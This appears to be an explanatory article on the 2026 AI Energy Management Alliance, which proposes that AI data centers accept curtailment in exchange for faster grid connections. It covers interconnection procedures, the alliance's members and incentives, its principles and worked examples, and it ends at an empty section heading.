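# The AI Energy Management Alliance: flexible data centers in exchange for faster grid connections

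## How a data center gets power from the grid

On 16 September 2026, the software company Emerald AI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia launched the AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA), a US trade group that opened with 18 members. The group proposes that AI data centers draw less power during the few hours of the year when the grid is under strain, in exchange for faster and larger connections from regulators and utilities. Connecting a large customer to the grid can currently take years.

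### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power added up over time. A data center that draws 100 MW for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), and one that did so for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 876,000 MWh, or nearly 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh). Households pay mostly for energy, but data centers are usually held up by limits on power during a small number of hours.

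Supply has to match demand from second to second, and the grid can store only a little. Utilities therefore size their plants and lines for peak demand, the highest demand of the year, which often comes on a very hot afternoon. Dalia Patino-Echeverri, a professor at Duke University, said in WUNC's *Study suggests utilities may be overbuilding and overspending* (2025) that "the rest of the year, the system is underutilized."

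Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*, puts average use of the grid at 50 percent and claims that moderate flexibility would make room for 100 GW of data centers. Varun Sivaram is the chief executive of Emerald AI, so an outside figure is useful. The usual measure is the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. The Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, gives a US average of 53 percent for 2016 to 2024, with individual power systems between 43 and 61 percent. Kahrl and Frick (2026), in *Speed to Power*, a study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assume 60 percent when they convert old sales forecasts into peak demand. The alliance's 50 percent is therefore only a little low. But a system-wide average is a poor guide to the load on any one line or transformer, and a single line or transformer can be enough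 to hold up a data center.

### From request to energization

Utilities historically managed every new connection themselves, whatever its size, according to ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers. They still do for houses, which connect to the distribution system, the smaller wires that run out from a substation. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy nonprofit RMI, puts the dividing line between distribution and transmission connections at roughly 20 MW. Customers above that normally connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, and interconnection (the process of study, approval and physical connection) runs roughly as follows.

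1. The developer and the local utility tell the transmission owner where the data center will stand, how many megawatts it needs, at what voltage and from what date.
2. They file a formal request, in some places with a study fee.
3. In a feasibility study, engineers use their judgment, without full simulations, to give a rough cost and timetable.
4. In a system impact study, they model the grid with the new load on it, and work out what somebody must build and who pays.
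5. In a facilities study, they design those works in enough detail to order parts. Even at this point the estimates are loose: National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* allows for costs 30 percent above or 15 percent below the figure given.
6. The customer signs an interconnection agreement, often with a large deposit or other security. Construction and testing follow, and then the utility energizes the site.

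*Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*, a set of engineers' slides, adds monitoring and compliance after the connection is live. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, warns in *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) that customers may be unable to energize their full load on the date they requested.

Most of the trouble starts in the system impact study. Engineers add the new load to a model of the existing grid, including upgrades due soon, and simulate the conditions most likely to cause problems, such as the summer and winter peaks. If the simulation shows violations of North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards, they design a network upgrade to fix them, such as a heavier conductor, a bigger transformer, or sometimes a new line. RMI notes that on a congested grid, the upgrade may be far from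 the data center.

The customer typically pays in full for its interconnection facilities, which are the breakers, transformers and short lines that tie the site to the grid. Network upgrades are separate, and the transmission provider usually spreads their cost across everyone it serves, so other customers have an interest in whether the upgrades happen.

Kahrl and Frick cite the timeline of American Transmission Company, which owns transmission lines in the upper Midwest. The company allows 6 to 18 months for planning and studies, and 18 to 60 months for construction when a project requires extending a line. By these figures, construction is the slowest phase, although Kahrl and Frick name construction as the slowest in one passage and the studies in another.

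None of these steps determines whether the region has enough power plants to serve the new data center. Power markets and utilities' resource plans are supposed to ensure that it does. In some places, the wait for new plants to connect to the grid may be the main bottleneck.

### Who decides

No single body can grant what AEMA asks for. The utility that owns the wires receives a data center's connection request, does most of the studies and builds the upgrades. In some states one company owns the transmission lines and another owns the distribution system, and both may have to study the same data center. The state's utility commission regulates retail service, which includes approving the tariff under which a data center buys power and deciding how the utility divides its costs among households, shops and industry.

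Regional grid operators run the transmission grid and the power market over a wide area, but their role in connecting customers varies widely. In the Midwest, transmission owners study new loads and give the results to the operator, MISO. In New York, the operator manages the system impact study. When Kahrl and Frick finished their research in February 2026, only the operators in New York, Texas and the central plains had a formal process for large loads. The threshold was 75 MW in Texas. For higher-voltage lines, it was 50 MW at the plains operator, SPP, and anything over 10 MW in New York. The Southeast, and the West outside California, have no regional grid operator.

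The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, and approves how a region shares the cost of its transmission lines. It has standard procedures for connecting power plants. Kahrl and Frick write that it had so far declined to create any for loads, such as data centers. According to Sivaram, in June 2026 it ordered the six grid operators under its authority to accommodate large loads that accept limits on how much power they take from the grid. FERC does not regulate interconnection in most of Texas, where ERCOT operates the grid and the state's legislature and utility commission set the rules.

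### Firm service, non-firm service and demand response

Suppose the line into a district can carry 1,000 MW, and the district's existing customers draw 950 MW in the hour of highest demand each year. A developer asks to connect a 100 MW data center.

Under firm service, the utility guarantees the full 100 MW at all hours outside emergencies. Its planners add this to the other customers' peak of 950 MW and find the line 50 MW short, so they order an upgrade, and the data center waits for it or opens at half size. But the line is short only when the other customers draw more than 900 MW. If that happens in 80 hours a year, with an average shortfall of 25 MW, the shortfall totals 2,000 MWh, or about 0.2 percent of the 876,000 MWh the data center would use in a year at full power. That shortfall can delay the project for as long as the upgrade takes to build.

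Under non-firm service, the data center connects to the existing line and accepts curtailment, a temporary cut in the power it draws from the grid. In the worst hour, it could draw only 50 MW. It could meet that limit by slowing its computing, running on batteries or starting its own generators, all of which would relieve the line equally. Non-firm service can end when the utility finishes the upgrade, or it can be permanent.

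Demand response is an older arrangement that people easily confuse with non-firm service. In demand response, the data center has firm service for its 100 MW, the utility has built for that load, and the utility or grid operator pays or credits the data center for using, say, 20 MW less than normal on a few afternoons. Kahrl and Frick distinguish the two by how planners treat them. Planners still count a demand-response customer's normal demand when they decide how much capacity the system needs, and they treat the promised cut as a resource they can use only so often and for so long. With the permanent non-firm service that Kahrl and Frick sketch, planners don't count the load, and nothing limits the number or length of the cuts, which could be extensive when capacity is short. The data center accepts those cuts so that it can connect without waiting for the upgrade.

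FERC's procedures have for years let power plants take "as available" access to the grid in return for lower connection costs and possibly an earlier connection date. Loads, such as data centers, have not had the same option. Early in 2026, Kahrl and Frick found no well-defined non-firm transmission service for loads, either inside or outside the regional grid operators' territory.

Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, attributes the delays to procedures that engineers designed for "flat, static electricity demand". There is some support for this. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, another Berkeley Lab study, estimate that data centers on average use only about half of the connection capacity they request, because operators want redundancy and room for maintenance. They add that this figure is not well documented.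 A connection study that assumes full draw in the peak hour may well test a case that never occurs.

Planners are cautious because a customer with firm service is entitled to its full amount even on the hottest afternoon, and they can rely on a promise to use less only as far as it can be enforced. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 300 MW load with 250 MW of on-site generation. Its owner might readily accept curtailment of the 50 MW it takes from the grid. But if planners treat it as a 50 MW customer and the generation fails, the other customers bear the risk.

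A flexible data center may not have to wait for a network upgrade, but it still has to wait for its own substation equipment. Manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*.

### How much demand, and how long a wait

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They build these estimates up from shipments of servers and chips. Among the assumptions they vary one at a time, the one about inference, the running of finished AI models to answer requests, changes the total most. If inference servers run harder, and draw more power while idle, than the central case assumes, the 2030 total rises by a fifth. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026),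 by the electric utilities' research institute EPRI, gives a similar range of 9 to 17 percent for 2030.

649 TWh over a year is an average draw of about 74 GW. If data centers keep using half of their connection capacity on average, they will need about 148 GW of connections. The research firm BNEF forecasts about 118 GW of data center demand in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Such figures are hard to compare because one forecaster may count average draw while another counts connection size.

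Growth in peak demand matters more for the grid than growth in total demand. NERC's latest ten-year forecast has summer peak demand rising 224 GW, or 24 percent, above 2025, mostly because of new data centers, Utility Dive reports. Its 2022 forecast was for growth of 55 GW, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that utilities' five-year growth forecasts rose even more steeply, from 24 GW to 166 GW within three years.

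Forecasts that change this quickly deserve some suspicion. Kahrl and Frick estimate that US utilities in the 1970s overestimated growth over five years by as much as the equivalent of about 130 GW of peak demand. Today, a developer may request connections for the same project from several utilities but build it only once, so the requests can overstate future demand. Electrical Contractor reports that the queue of large loads in Texas totaled about 410 GW in April 2026, nearly three times the connection capacity that Smith and colleagues expect all US data centers to need in 2030.

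Reliable figures on waiting times are scarcer, because most utilities do not publish their queues. RMI gives a range of "several months to several years". Most of the alarming figures come from Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Axios (2024) reported that the utility there, Dominion Energy, typically took three to four years to connect a large customer before it warned in August 2024 that the wait could reach seven. The longer wait applied only to data centers above 100 MW, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024). Electrical Contractor still gives seven years as the average there for a 100 MW connection. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* reports waits of more than eight years in PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia, but it describes data centers as joining a queue already full of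 power plants, so the figure may partly reflect how long the plants wait.

On American Transmission Company's schedule, a data center that needs a line extension would wait between two and six and a half years. Sivaram writes that a new data center "can wait a decade or more", and the trade site MarketScale repeats a Forbes claim of up to 14 years in Northern Virginia. Sivaram's decade is an advocate's upper figure, which is longer than the wait Dominion announced for its largest customers and does not apply to the country as a whole.

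## Who founded the alliance and who joined it

AEMA opened with 21 members: its three founders and 18 launch partners. A few run data centers or need more of them. Most sell something that data centers or the grid would need, such as chips, electricity, batteries or software.

### The group it replaced

AEMA is a relaunch of an older trade group, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance. Two days before the launch, Sivaram told reporters that the older group dated from 2014 and had become "largely inactive" (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*).

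Three sellers of demand response, EnerNOC, Comverge and Johnson Controls, set up the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Wellinghoff to Advise New Demand Response Trade Association* (2014). Such companies sign up factories, shops and offices that can use less power on request, and sell the combined reduction to utilities and grid operators. The founders took on Jon Wellinghoff, a former chairman of FERC, as strategic counsel. Greentech Media's *Jon Wellinghoff Joins Forces With Demand Response Heavyweights for New Advocacy Group* lists Walmart, a large customer, as a founding member. The alliance's April 2014 press release, *Demand Response Exceeds Expectations in Texas During January Grid Emergency*, adds two more members from the customers' side: the aluminum producer Alcoa and ELCON, an association of large industrial power users.

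The main link between the two groups is Frank Lacey, who was vice chairman of the Advanced Energy Management Alliance in 2014 while working for Comverge. He is now AEMA's executive director, according to *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026). None of the companies on the 2014 lists is among the 2026 launch partners.

AEMA's launch partners in 2026 include utilities and power producers, two groups that were at odds with its three founding companies in 2014. That year, the companies defended demand response before Pennsylvania's utility commission after utilities and power producers had questioned what the programs cost. The demand-response companies called the dispute a turf war, Microgrid Knowledge reported. Utilities and power producers probably see flexible data centers differently because they are new customers, whereas ordinary demand response reduces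 what existing customers buy when power is most expensive.

The new group has a narrower focus than the Advanced Energy Management Alliance and is more open about its politics. Sivaram says no other trade association is "laser focused on flexible AI data centers", according to Heatmap News' *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026). In 2014, the older group's first executive director, Katherine Hamilton, had Utility Dive correct an article that called it a lobbying group. She said it would work on communications, education and "advocacy on regulatory issues". The new group plans to make its case to federal and state regulators, regional grid operators and utilities, Harder reports, and Sivaram adds governors to the list.

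### Counting the members

Published counts of the membership differ. Sivaram wrote that AEMA "launches with 18 member companies", but did not make clear whether that included the founders. Harder counted 20 companies and organizations. Stan, working from the launch announcement, names 18 launch partners besides the three founders, for a total of 21. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium*, also gives 18 besides the founders. Stan's figure is the best supported, because anyone can check it against the names. Harder's story went online four hours before Nvidia published its announcement and gives no full list, so it is hard to tell which member its count leaves out.

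| Launch partner | What it does |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develops the Claude AI models |
| Analog Devices | Makes chips, including chips that measure and manage power |
| National Grid | Runs utilities in New York and Massachusetts, and the high-voltage grid in England and Wales |
| AES | Generates power and owns utilities in Indiana and Ohio |
| RWE | German power producer with wind, solar and battery projects in the US |
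| Constellation | Power producer with the largest US fleet of nuclear plants |
| NRG | Generates power and sells it to homes and businesses |
| Calibrant Energy | Installs batteries and generation at customers' sites |
| Fluence | Sells large batteries and the software to run them |
| Generate Capital | Finances and owns clean-energy projects |
| Verrus | Develops data centers that use batteries to lower their grid draw |
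| Voltus | Pays businesses to cut demand and sells the combined cuts |
| Camus | Sells utilities software for managing local grids |
| Encoord | Sells software that simulates energy networks for planners |
| GridUnity | Sells software for processing interconnection requests |
| Splight | Sells software for moving more power over existing lines |
| ClearPath | Nonprofit that advocates conservative clean-energy policy |
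| PassKey | Unclear from the launch coverage |

The 21 members are not all independent of each other. Nvidia invests in Emerald AI, and the two are working together on a data center of about 100 MW in Manassas, Virginia. Verrus came out of Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm with roots in Google's parent company, Alphabet. AES and the engineering company Siemens founded Fluence.

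### What they stand to gain

The alliance appeals to data center developers because it offers a more practical route to power in places with little spare capacity, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google & Nvidia launch grid-flexible alliance*. The 100 MW data center in the earlier example would lose about 2,000 of the 876,000 MWh it could use in a year to curtailment, but it would lose all of them for each year it waited for a connection. Connecting one year sooner would therefore make up for more than 400 years of curtailment. Real curtailment could be much heavier than in the example, and interrupting a computing job may do more harm than the lost energy suggests, but a developer could accept a good deal of both and still benefit from connecting sooner.

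Google would gain in this way. It already has agreements with utilities that let it cut about 1 GW of demand when needed, so if regulators begin to reward flexibility, it could benefit before competitors that have yet to arrange any. Tyler Norris, who spoke for Google at the launch, was the lead author of the Duke University study of spare grid capacity, *Rethinking Load Growth*, which he wrote before joining the company. Anthropic has an interest because it needs computing capacity, much of which it rents from cloud companies, and those companies need power.

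Nvidia sells chips for AI data centers, and a customer without a grid connection has little use for them. It also offers operators DSX Flex, a software tool that manages a site's grid draw, batteries and generators, partly in response to signals from the utility. Deutscher reports that the tool is for data centers using Nvidia's Rubin chips, so rules that favor flexible sites could also help Nvidia sell those chips.

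Emerald AI depends more on the alliance's success than either of the other founders. Its main product, Emerald Conductor, lowers the power use of server clusters when the grid is under stress, and the company says it limits the effect on computing work. Few data centers would have much reason to pay for it if they could get firm connections quickly. They will buy it if flexibility gets them power sooner or earns them payments from a utility.

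Fluence and Calibrant Energy could sell batteries to the same data centers, and Generate Capital could finance the purchases. These companies are therefore competitors of Emerald AI as well as allies, because a site with enough batteries could get through a curtailment without slowing its computing. AEMA does not favor either technology, so each member can sell its own. Voltus could bring data centers into the business it already runs with other large customers.

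Camus, Encoord, GridUnity and Splight offer software for planning or running the grid. Connecting a flexible data center takes more analysis than connecting a firm one, because engineers have to work out in which hours the grid falls short and by how much. The data center then has to be told when to cut its power use. Utilities that offer such connections widely would probably need new software for both tasks.

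The power producers would gain a large customer. Even with curtailment, the data center in the example would buy nearly as much energy as one with firm service. Two of the producers, AES and Constellation, were already working with Nvidia and Emerald AI on flexible data centers in March 2026, as NVIDIA (2026) announced.

But power producers also make money from scarcity. Prices are highest when supply is tight, and in some regions plants earn separate payments for being available when demand peaks. A firm data center would raise both kinds of income more than a flexible one would. So a producer has good reason to prefer a flexible data center to none, but less reason to prefer it to a firm one that could connect just as soon.

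Utilities have mixed incentives as well. Mitchell writes that AEMA's model would give them more visibility and control over very large customers, and that standard definitions of curtailment and emergency response would make those customers more predictable. Utilities would also sell more power over their existing wires. Sivaram warns that developers who cannot get a connection are building campuses with their own generation, which deprives utilities of revenue. But a regulated utility earns a return on the money it invests in its grid, so it forgoes that return when it avoids an upgrade. This matters less if the utility has plenty of other things to build, as most do at present.

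Large cloud companies and utilities were looking for an arrangement like this before AEMA existed. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that the cloud companies wanted their data centers online and utilities wanted to connect them, but that both still lacked common operating guidelines. A trade group with members from both sides could reasonably write them.

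Very few members would have to cut power use themselves. Google runs data centers on a large scale, Verrus develops them, and Anthropic uses them for its computing. Nvidia and Emerald AI are involved in the Manassas project. Nearly all the other members would sell to flexible data centers.

### Who is missing

Google is the only one of the largest US cloud companies on the launch list; Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are absent. Among the leading AI labs, Anthropic and Google are members, while OpenAI, Meta and xAI are not. The big companies that lease out data center space, such as Equinix and Digital Realty, are also missing, although Sivaram names Digital Realty as a partner in the Virginia project.

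Most large US utilities are absent too, including American Electric Power, Duke Energy, Southern Company and Dominion Energy, whose territory in Northern Virginia has some of the longest reported waits. Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned utility in California, is also absent, though Sivaram credits it with the country's first interconnection program for flexible loads.

Parker writes that AEMA "convenes the full value chain" and counts regional grid operators as part of it, but none is among the launch partners. Mitchell reports more carefully that the founding members said the alliance will seek participation from grid operators and others. Grid operators are also among the bodies that AEMA intends to persuade.

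The launch partners of the AI Energy Management Alliance include no consumer advocate and no representative of the towns where data centers are located. The alliance argues that flexible data centers will hold down other people's electricity bills, but none of its launch partners has the job of representing those people. The Advanced Energy Management Alliance at least included industrial customers such as Alcoa, which pay for the grid along with everyone else.

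A company can support flexible data centers without joining AEMA, so absence from the launch list doesn't imply opposition. Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra are not on the list, but they were part of the collaboration that Nvidia and Emerald AI announced in March.

### Pledges and activity since the launch

The alliance's members did not pledge any flexible capacity at the launch. Parker's statement for Nvidia sets out principles for regulators and utilities to adopt, on matters such as technical obligations and cost sharing, but does not commit any member to a number of megawatts, a site or a date. Google's 1 GW comes from its own agreements with utilities, and Deutscher notes that Google announced reaching that level in March, six months before the launch. The Manassas data center is likewise a project of the companies building it rather than the alliance.

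Sivaram told Harder that a data center should have to offer "verifiable and enforceable" cuts before it gets a faster or larger connection. That condition would apply whether or not the data center's owner belongs to AEMA. As far as the launch statements show, a company that joins agrees to support the principles but does not have to cut its own demand.

According to Deutscher, AEMA's first task is to develop best practices for flexible data centers, including how they should respond to power outages. AEMA wants builders to adopt these practices before they switch a site on. It also wants to standardize the measures operators use and encourage companies to share technical data.

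No reports turned up of a new member, a regulatory filing or a public statement by AEMA between the start of October and early December 2026. That is a short time for a new trade group, and members can file comments with regulators under their own names. But the period was important for its cause because in November the regional grid operators sent FERC their proposals for connecting large loads, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, and some of the other operators made flexible demand a focus of their plans.

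## What the alliance offers and what it asks in return

Under AEMA's bargain, a data center that commits to curtailment gets a faster and larger connection than a customer who makes no such commitment. Something like this trade already exists where power is scarce. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom*, write that developers in such markets increasingly have to bring either their own power or flexibility. AEMA wants the second choice to be a standard offer with known terms. Its case has five premises:

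1. The grid has room for more demand outside a small number of hours.
2. AI data centers can stay out of those hours.
3. Regulators and utilities can offer these data centers a faster route than the ordinary one.
4. Utilities can enforce the promise, so planners can safely leave the curtailable megawatts out of the peak.
5. Other customers and host communities gain, or at least do not lose.

If the first premise fails at a site, the data center faces so many hours of curtailment that the offer is worth little. If the fourth fails, planners have to build for the full load anyway, and the data center has no claim to a faster connection. A developer could benefit from the deal even if the fifth were false, but regulators answer to the other customers and would have little reason to agree. The third depends partly on politics. At the end of November 2026, *Data centers aren't getting the federal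 fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules facing developers as more fractured than ever.

### The four principles

Parker sets out four principles that AEMA wants regulators and utilities to adopt.

A data center and its utility would agree on terms for ride-through, curtailment and contingency response before the site connects. Ride-through is the ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance, which a very large site can make worse by dropping off the grid all at once. Contingency response is what the site does when a line or a power plant suddenly fails.

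In Construction Dive, Mansi Shah, Emerald AI's head of product, describes the company's curtailment arrangements, in which the utility would set the largest cut, the minimum notice, and the number and length of cuts, while the data center would set floors that protect critical work. A developer needs these numbers early because it cannot choose a battery without knowing how long the longest cut might last. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a utility could either cap the hours of curtailment or publish the probabilities and let the developer judge. A cap is easier to plan around, but it leaves the utility with the risk of an unusually bad year.

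**Standard requirements, metrics and data sharing.** Common rules would let a developer use one design in many places. Joe Reele of the equipment maker Schneider Electric points out in Construction Dive that there are now 50 state jurisdictions and many proprietary software platforms. EPRI has proposed five classes of flexibility, covering rare extreme stress, daily or weekly peaks, long energy shortages, sudden swings in supply or demand, and frequency stabilization. A site that can provide one class may not be able to provide another.

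Developers would have to give the utility data on the site's load, and in return they would need data on where and when the grid has room. Brancucci and colleagues call this grid information largely opaque. They modeled a 500 MW data center at six sites, all within about 125 miles of each other. The firm capacity available ranged from 154 MW at one site to the full 500 MW at two others.

The reward is a faster, "risk-adjusted" pathway to a grid connection, which Parker reserves for customers that make "credible and verifiable" commitments. He does not define "risk-adjusted", but it probably means that the speed of the connection should depend on how likely the customer's promised cut in power use is to fail. A customer offering a battery under the utility's control would then be connected sooner than one promising to pause computing jobs.

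Sivaram's own condition, "verifiable and enforceable", is stricter. A meter can show that a data center failed to cut its demand, but it doesn't enable the utility to force the cut. Chris Karwick, chief operating officer of Silicon Valley Power, told Construction Dive that his utility must have full control of the breaker that feeds the site in exchange for a faster connection.

**Costs that reflect impacts and benefits.** Customers usually share the cost of network upgrades, so a firm data center can cause an upgrade that others help pay for, while a flexible one that avoids the upgrade may get no credit. Parker wants charges to reflect benefits such as avoided upgrades and better ramping (raising or lowering demand quickly). If the principle were applied consistently, a data center would also pay more when it causes an upgrade, but both of his examples are benefits.

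### Technology-neutral and performance-based

A performance-based rule specifies the service a site must deliver and lets the operator choose the method. It might require a campus to cut its grid draw by 200 MW within ten minutes of a signal and hold that reduction for four hours. In comments to FERC, ACC (2025) gives the example of some projects complying through real-time forecasting and others through storage or flexible load management.

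The response time, duration and notice period set in such a rule can still favor one technology over another. Batteries suit a response within a second, generators suit a cut of sixteen hours, and pausing computing jobs is easier with some notice. AEMA's members sell several of these products, so they could agree on neutrality and still disagree about these requirements.

Neutrality can also harm the neighbors. A rule that measures only the draw from the grid treats a gas engine and a battery alike, although only the engine produces exhaust.

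### A 500 MW campus

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW at a site where the grid can guarantee only 300 MW in the peak hour. The utility can provide ordinary service in two years, but the upgrade needed for the other 200 MW takes six. Brancucci and colleagues make similar assumptions, allowing two years for an ordinary connection and five to seven for major upgrades.

The table compares the developer's three choices over the four years between the earliest possible connection and the end of the upgrade, for a campus running at full capacity. It assumes 50 hours of curtailment a year, since on-site resources in the study ran for 40 to 70 hours.

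| Choice | Power during the four years | Energy from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the upgrade | None | 0 TWh |
| Connect at 300 MW | 300 MW, firm | 10.5 TWh |
| Connect at 500 MW, with 200 MW curtailable | 500 MW, falling to 300 MW on request | 17.5 TWh |

The campus gets about 7 TWh more from the curtailable connection than from the 300 MW connection. It loses only 0.04 TWh to cuts, a curtailment rate of about 0.2 percent.

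But the campus has to be ready to cut its grid draw by 200 MW for all of a four-hour event, a total of 800 MWh. Batteries could supply all of it if the developer bought 200 MW of them with four hours of storage. Without batteries, the campus would have to pause computing that makes up 40 percent of its load. If it could pause 25 percent, the limit in the study, pausing would cover 125 MW and batteries the other 75 MW, or 300 MWh.

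The task shrinks further if the campus never draws its full 500 MW. Brancucci and colleagues assume an actual peak of about 435 MW. The campus would then have to cut only 135 MW, and if it paused a quarter of its computing, it would need about 105 MWh from batteries.

Four hours is fairly mild, however. At the most constrained site in the study, the longest transmission event lasted 16 hours and required 2,299 MWh. Generation shortages added about 32 hours of possible curtailment a year at every site, in two or three events that could also last around 16 hours. An 800 MWh battery supplying 200 MW would be empty after four hours, and generators or a longer pause in computing would have to cover the remaining hours.

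The 300 MW of firm service requires power plants as well as power lines. Brancucci and colleagues assume that PJM has no generation to spare and that new plants take about five years. The data centers in their study reach full power in two years only because they also buy or build generating capacity for their firm share. At one site with a firm limit of 326 MW, this meant 202 MW of on-site gas generation. In a region short of power plants, agreeing to curtailment may not be enough to get a data center connected early.

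The study estimates the added cost of flexibility and capacity at $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion per site over the life of the project. It estimates that a developer gains more than it spends if it connects at least two years sooner, assuming annual revenue of $8 million per megawatt. The main result, that flexible data centers connect three to five years faster, follows from the assumed construction times and has not been observed at real sites. Google funded the study and reviewed it before publication. Camus and Encoord, two of the organizations that produced it, later became AEMA launch partners, and Sivaram was an outside contributor to the study.

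### Paid cuts, blackouts and price response

AEMA's bargain rewards data centers for cutting demand with a faster grid connection instead of the money offered by paid demand response. PJM proposed a voluntary program in 2025 that would give large loads credits for cutting demand in emergencies, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). Isaac Barrow of the utility Portland General Electric told Construction Dive that traditional bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will cut such lucrative work. At $8 million a year per megawatt, computing brings in about $900 per MWh, so a credit would have to be at least that large to replace the lost revenue. Connecting a year sooner would bring in the full $8 million per megawatt.

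In emergency load shedding, a grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers to keep the system from failing. Even customers with firm service can lose power, usually with no say. A flexible data center would agree years in advance to reduce its power use when needed, and utilities would call on it before disconnecting anyone else. If it fails to respond, the utility may have to open the breaker, which would affect the site much like a blackout.

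Many customers also use less power when it is expensive. They can stop whenever they like, so planners cannot rely on it. Both kinds of behavior appear in the model of Brancucci and colleagues. The grid was available to the data centers in more than 99 percent of hours, but they took only 95 to 96 percent of their energy from it, because their own equipment was sometimes cheaper. Most of that reduction in grid use was voluntary, and only the cuts in the constrained hours would count toward a faster connection.

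### Campuses that leave the grid

A developer can also build its own power plant instead of connecting to the grid. A flexible data center may have generators too, but it takes most of its energy from the grid.

Sivaram argues that going off the grid deprives utilities of revenue and raises the cost of AI because it is expensive and complicated. He adds that private power plants compete with utilities for the same turbines and transformers, which raises costs for everyone else.

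Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, adds pollution to the list. He cites a 7.6 GW gas-powered campus that Amazon is developing in West Texas and a nearby one of about 2 GW that Microsoft is developing with Chevron. If developers built every off-grid gas project that BNEF tracks, US power-sector emissions would rise by 20 to 33 percent, although many are speculative. An off-grid gas campus burns gas all the time, while gas supplies about 40 percent of the power on the US grid.

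The main argument for leaving the grid is speed. Pomerantz, a critic of both off-grid campuses and utilities, accepts that developers leave because utilities and grid operators move too slowly. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) also treats the wait as the problem that grid connection has to solve. Other advantages are that no utility can curtail an off-grid campus, and that other customers do not have to pay for upgrades on its behalf or trust it to cut its demand on a hot afternoon.

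Developers choose this route for its speed, but how much time it saves is less clear. 404 Media reports that a builder can finish a data center in under a year, but that new generation for it could take a decade. The choice of engines may explain part of this discrepancy. According to Pomerantz, the efficient turbines designed for continuous use are in short supply, so many projects plan to use other types that pollute more when they run all day.

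Sivaram's point about turbines also applies to some flexible data centers. The modeled site with the 326 MW firm limit needed 213 MW of gas generation in total. To meet the same 435 MW peak off the grid, it would need at least twice as much, plus spares. With a grid connection, the site would still compete for equipment, but it would need less.

Developers can also combine the two routes. Digitimes describes an Nvidia design for campuses that start on their own generation and batteries and later become flexible customers of the grid. For a developer facing a long wait, this may be more attractive than either route alone.

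### Clear rules or a special lane

Some supporters of flexible data centers do not want a special connection process for them. *Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster* (Madaeni, 2026) argues that projects should have a clearer path to service if they make their demand more predictable, controllable and financially secure. Seyed Madaeni runs Verse, which sells battery software to data centers and counts Nvidia among its investors. Energy Connects' *Nvidia-Backed Startup Aims to Speed AI Data Center Grid Connections* describes Emerald AI's software as similar to Verse's. The companies on both sides of this disagreement would profit from flexible data centers.

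AEMA already asks for clear rules in its first two principles. How much more it needs depends on whether data centers would connect faster by avoiding an upgrade or by moving ahead of other customers in the queue. Parker does not say which he means.

Clear rules could make the network upgrade unnecessary by having engineers study the 500 MW campus as a 300 MW load in the peak hour. The campus could then connect early without moving ahead of others in the queue. A policy brief from the Nicholas Institute recommends that regulators require utilities to count flexibility commitments this way. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise envisages studies based on guaranteed operating profiles, under which a data center adds nothing to the peak.

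The same Nicholas Institute brief also recommends the special lane, in which utilities would study loads with long-term, binding commitments before others, because speed is the strongest incentive to take part. A project that needs no upgrade gains little if it waits years to be studied.

A utility has a limited number of engineers, and every project that moves up the queue pushes another one back. A hospital or a factory may have applied first but be unable to stop work on request. Large AI companies can also afford batteries that other customers cannot. When FERC asked for comments on the wider question of connecting large loads, it received nearly 200. Latitude Media found the commenters divided between those who saw AI data centers as national security assets that need a federal fast lane and those who wanted to protect the grid from unproven loads.

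Supporters can reply that any large customer could have the same terms, and that flexible projects leave less construction for the customers behind them in line. This reply is stronger for the 200 MW of curtailable service in the example, which takes no capacity from anyone in the peak hour, than for the 300 MW of firm service, which takes capacity the next customer in line might have wanted.

A utility could deal with this by connecting the whole campus early on a curtailable basis and making it wait its turn for the firm 300 MW. Until then, the campus would have to be ready to cut its draw much further, perhaps to zero, whenever customers ahead of it needed the capacity.

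## How much spare capacity the US grid has outside peak hours

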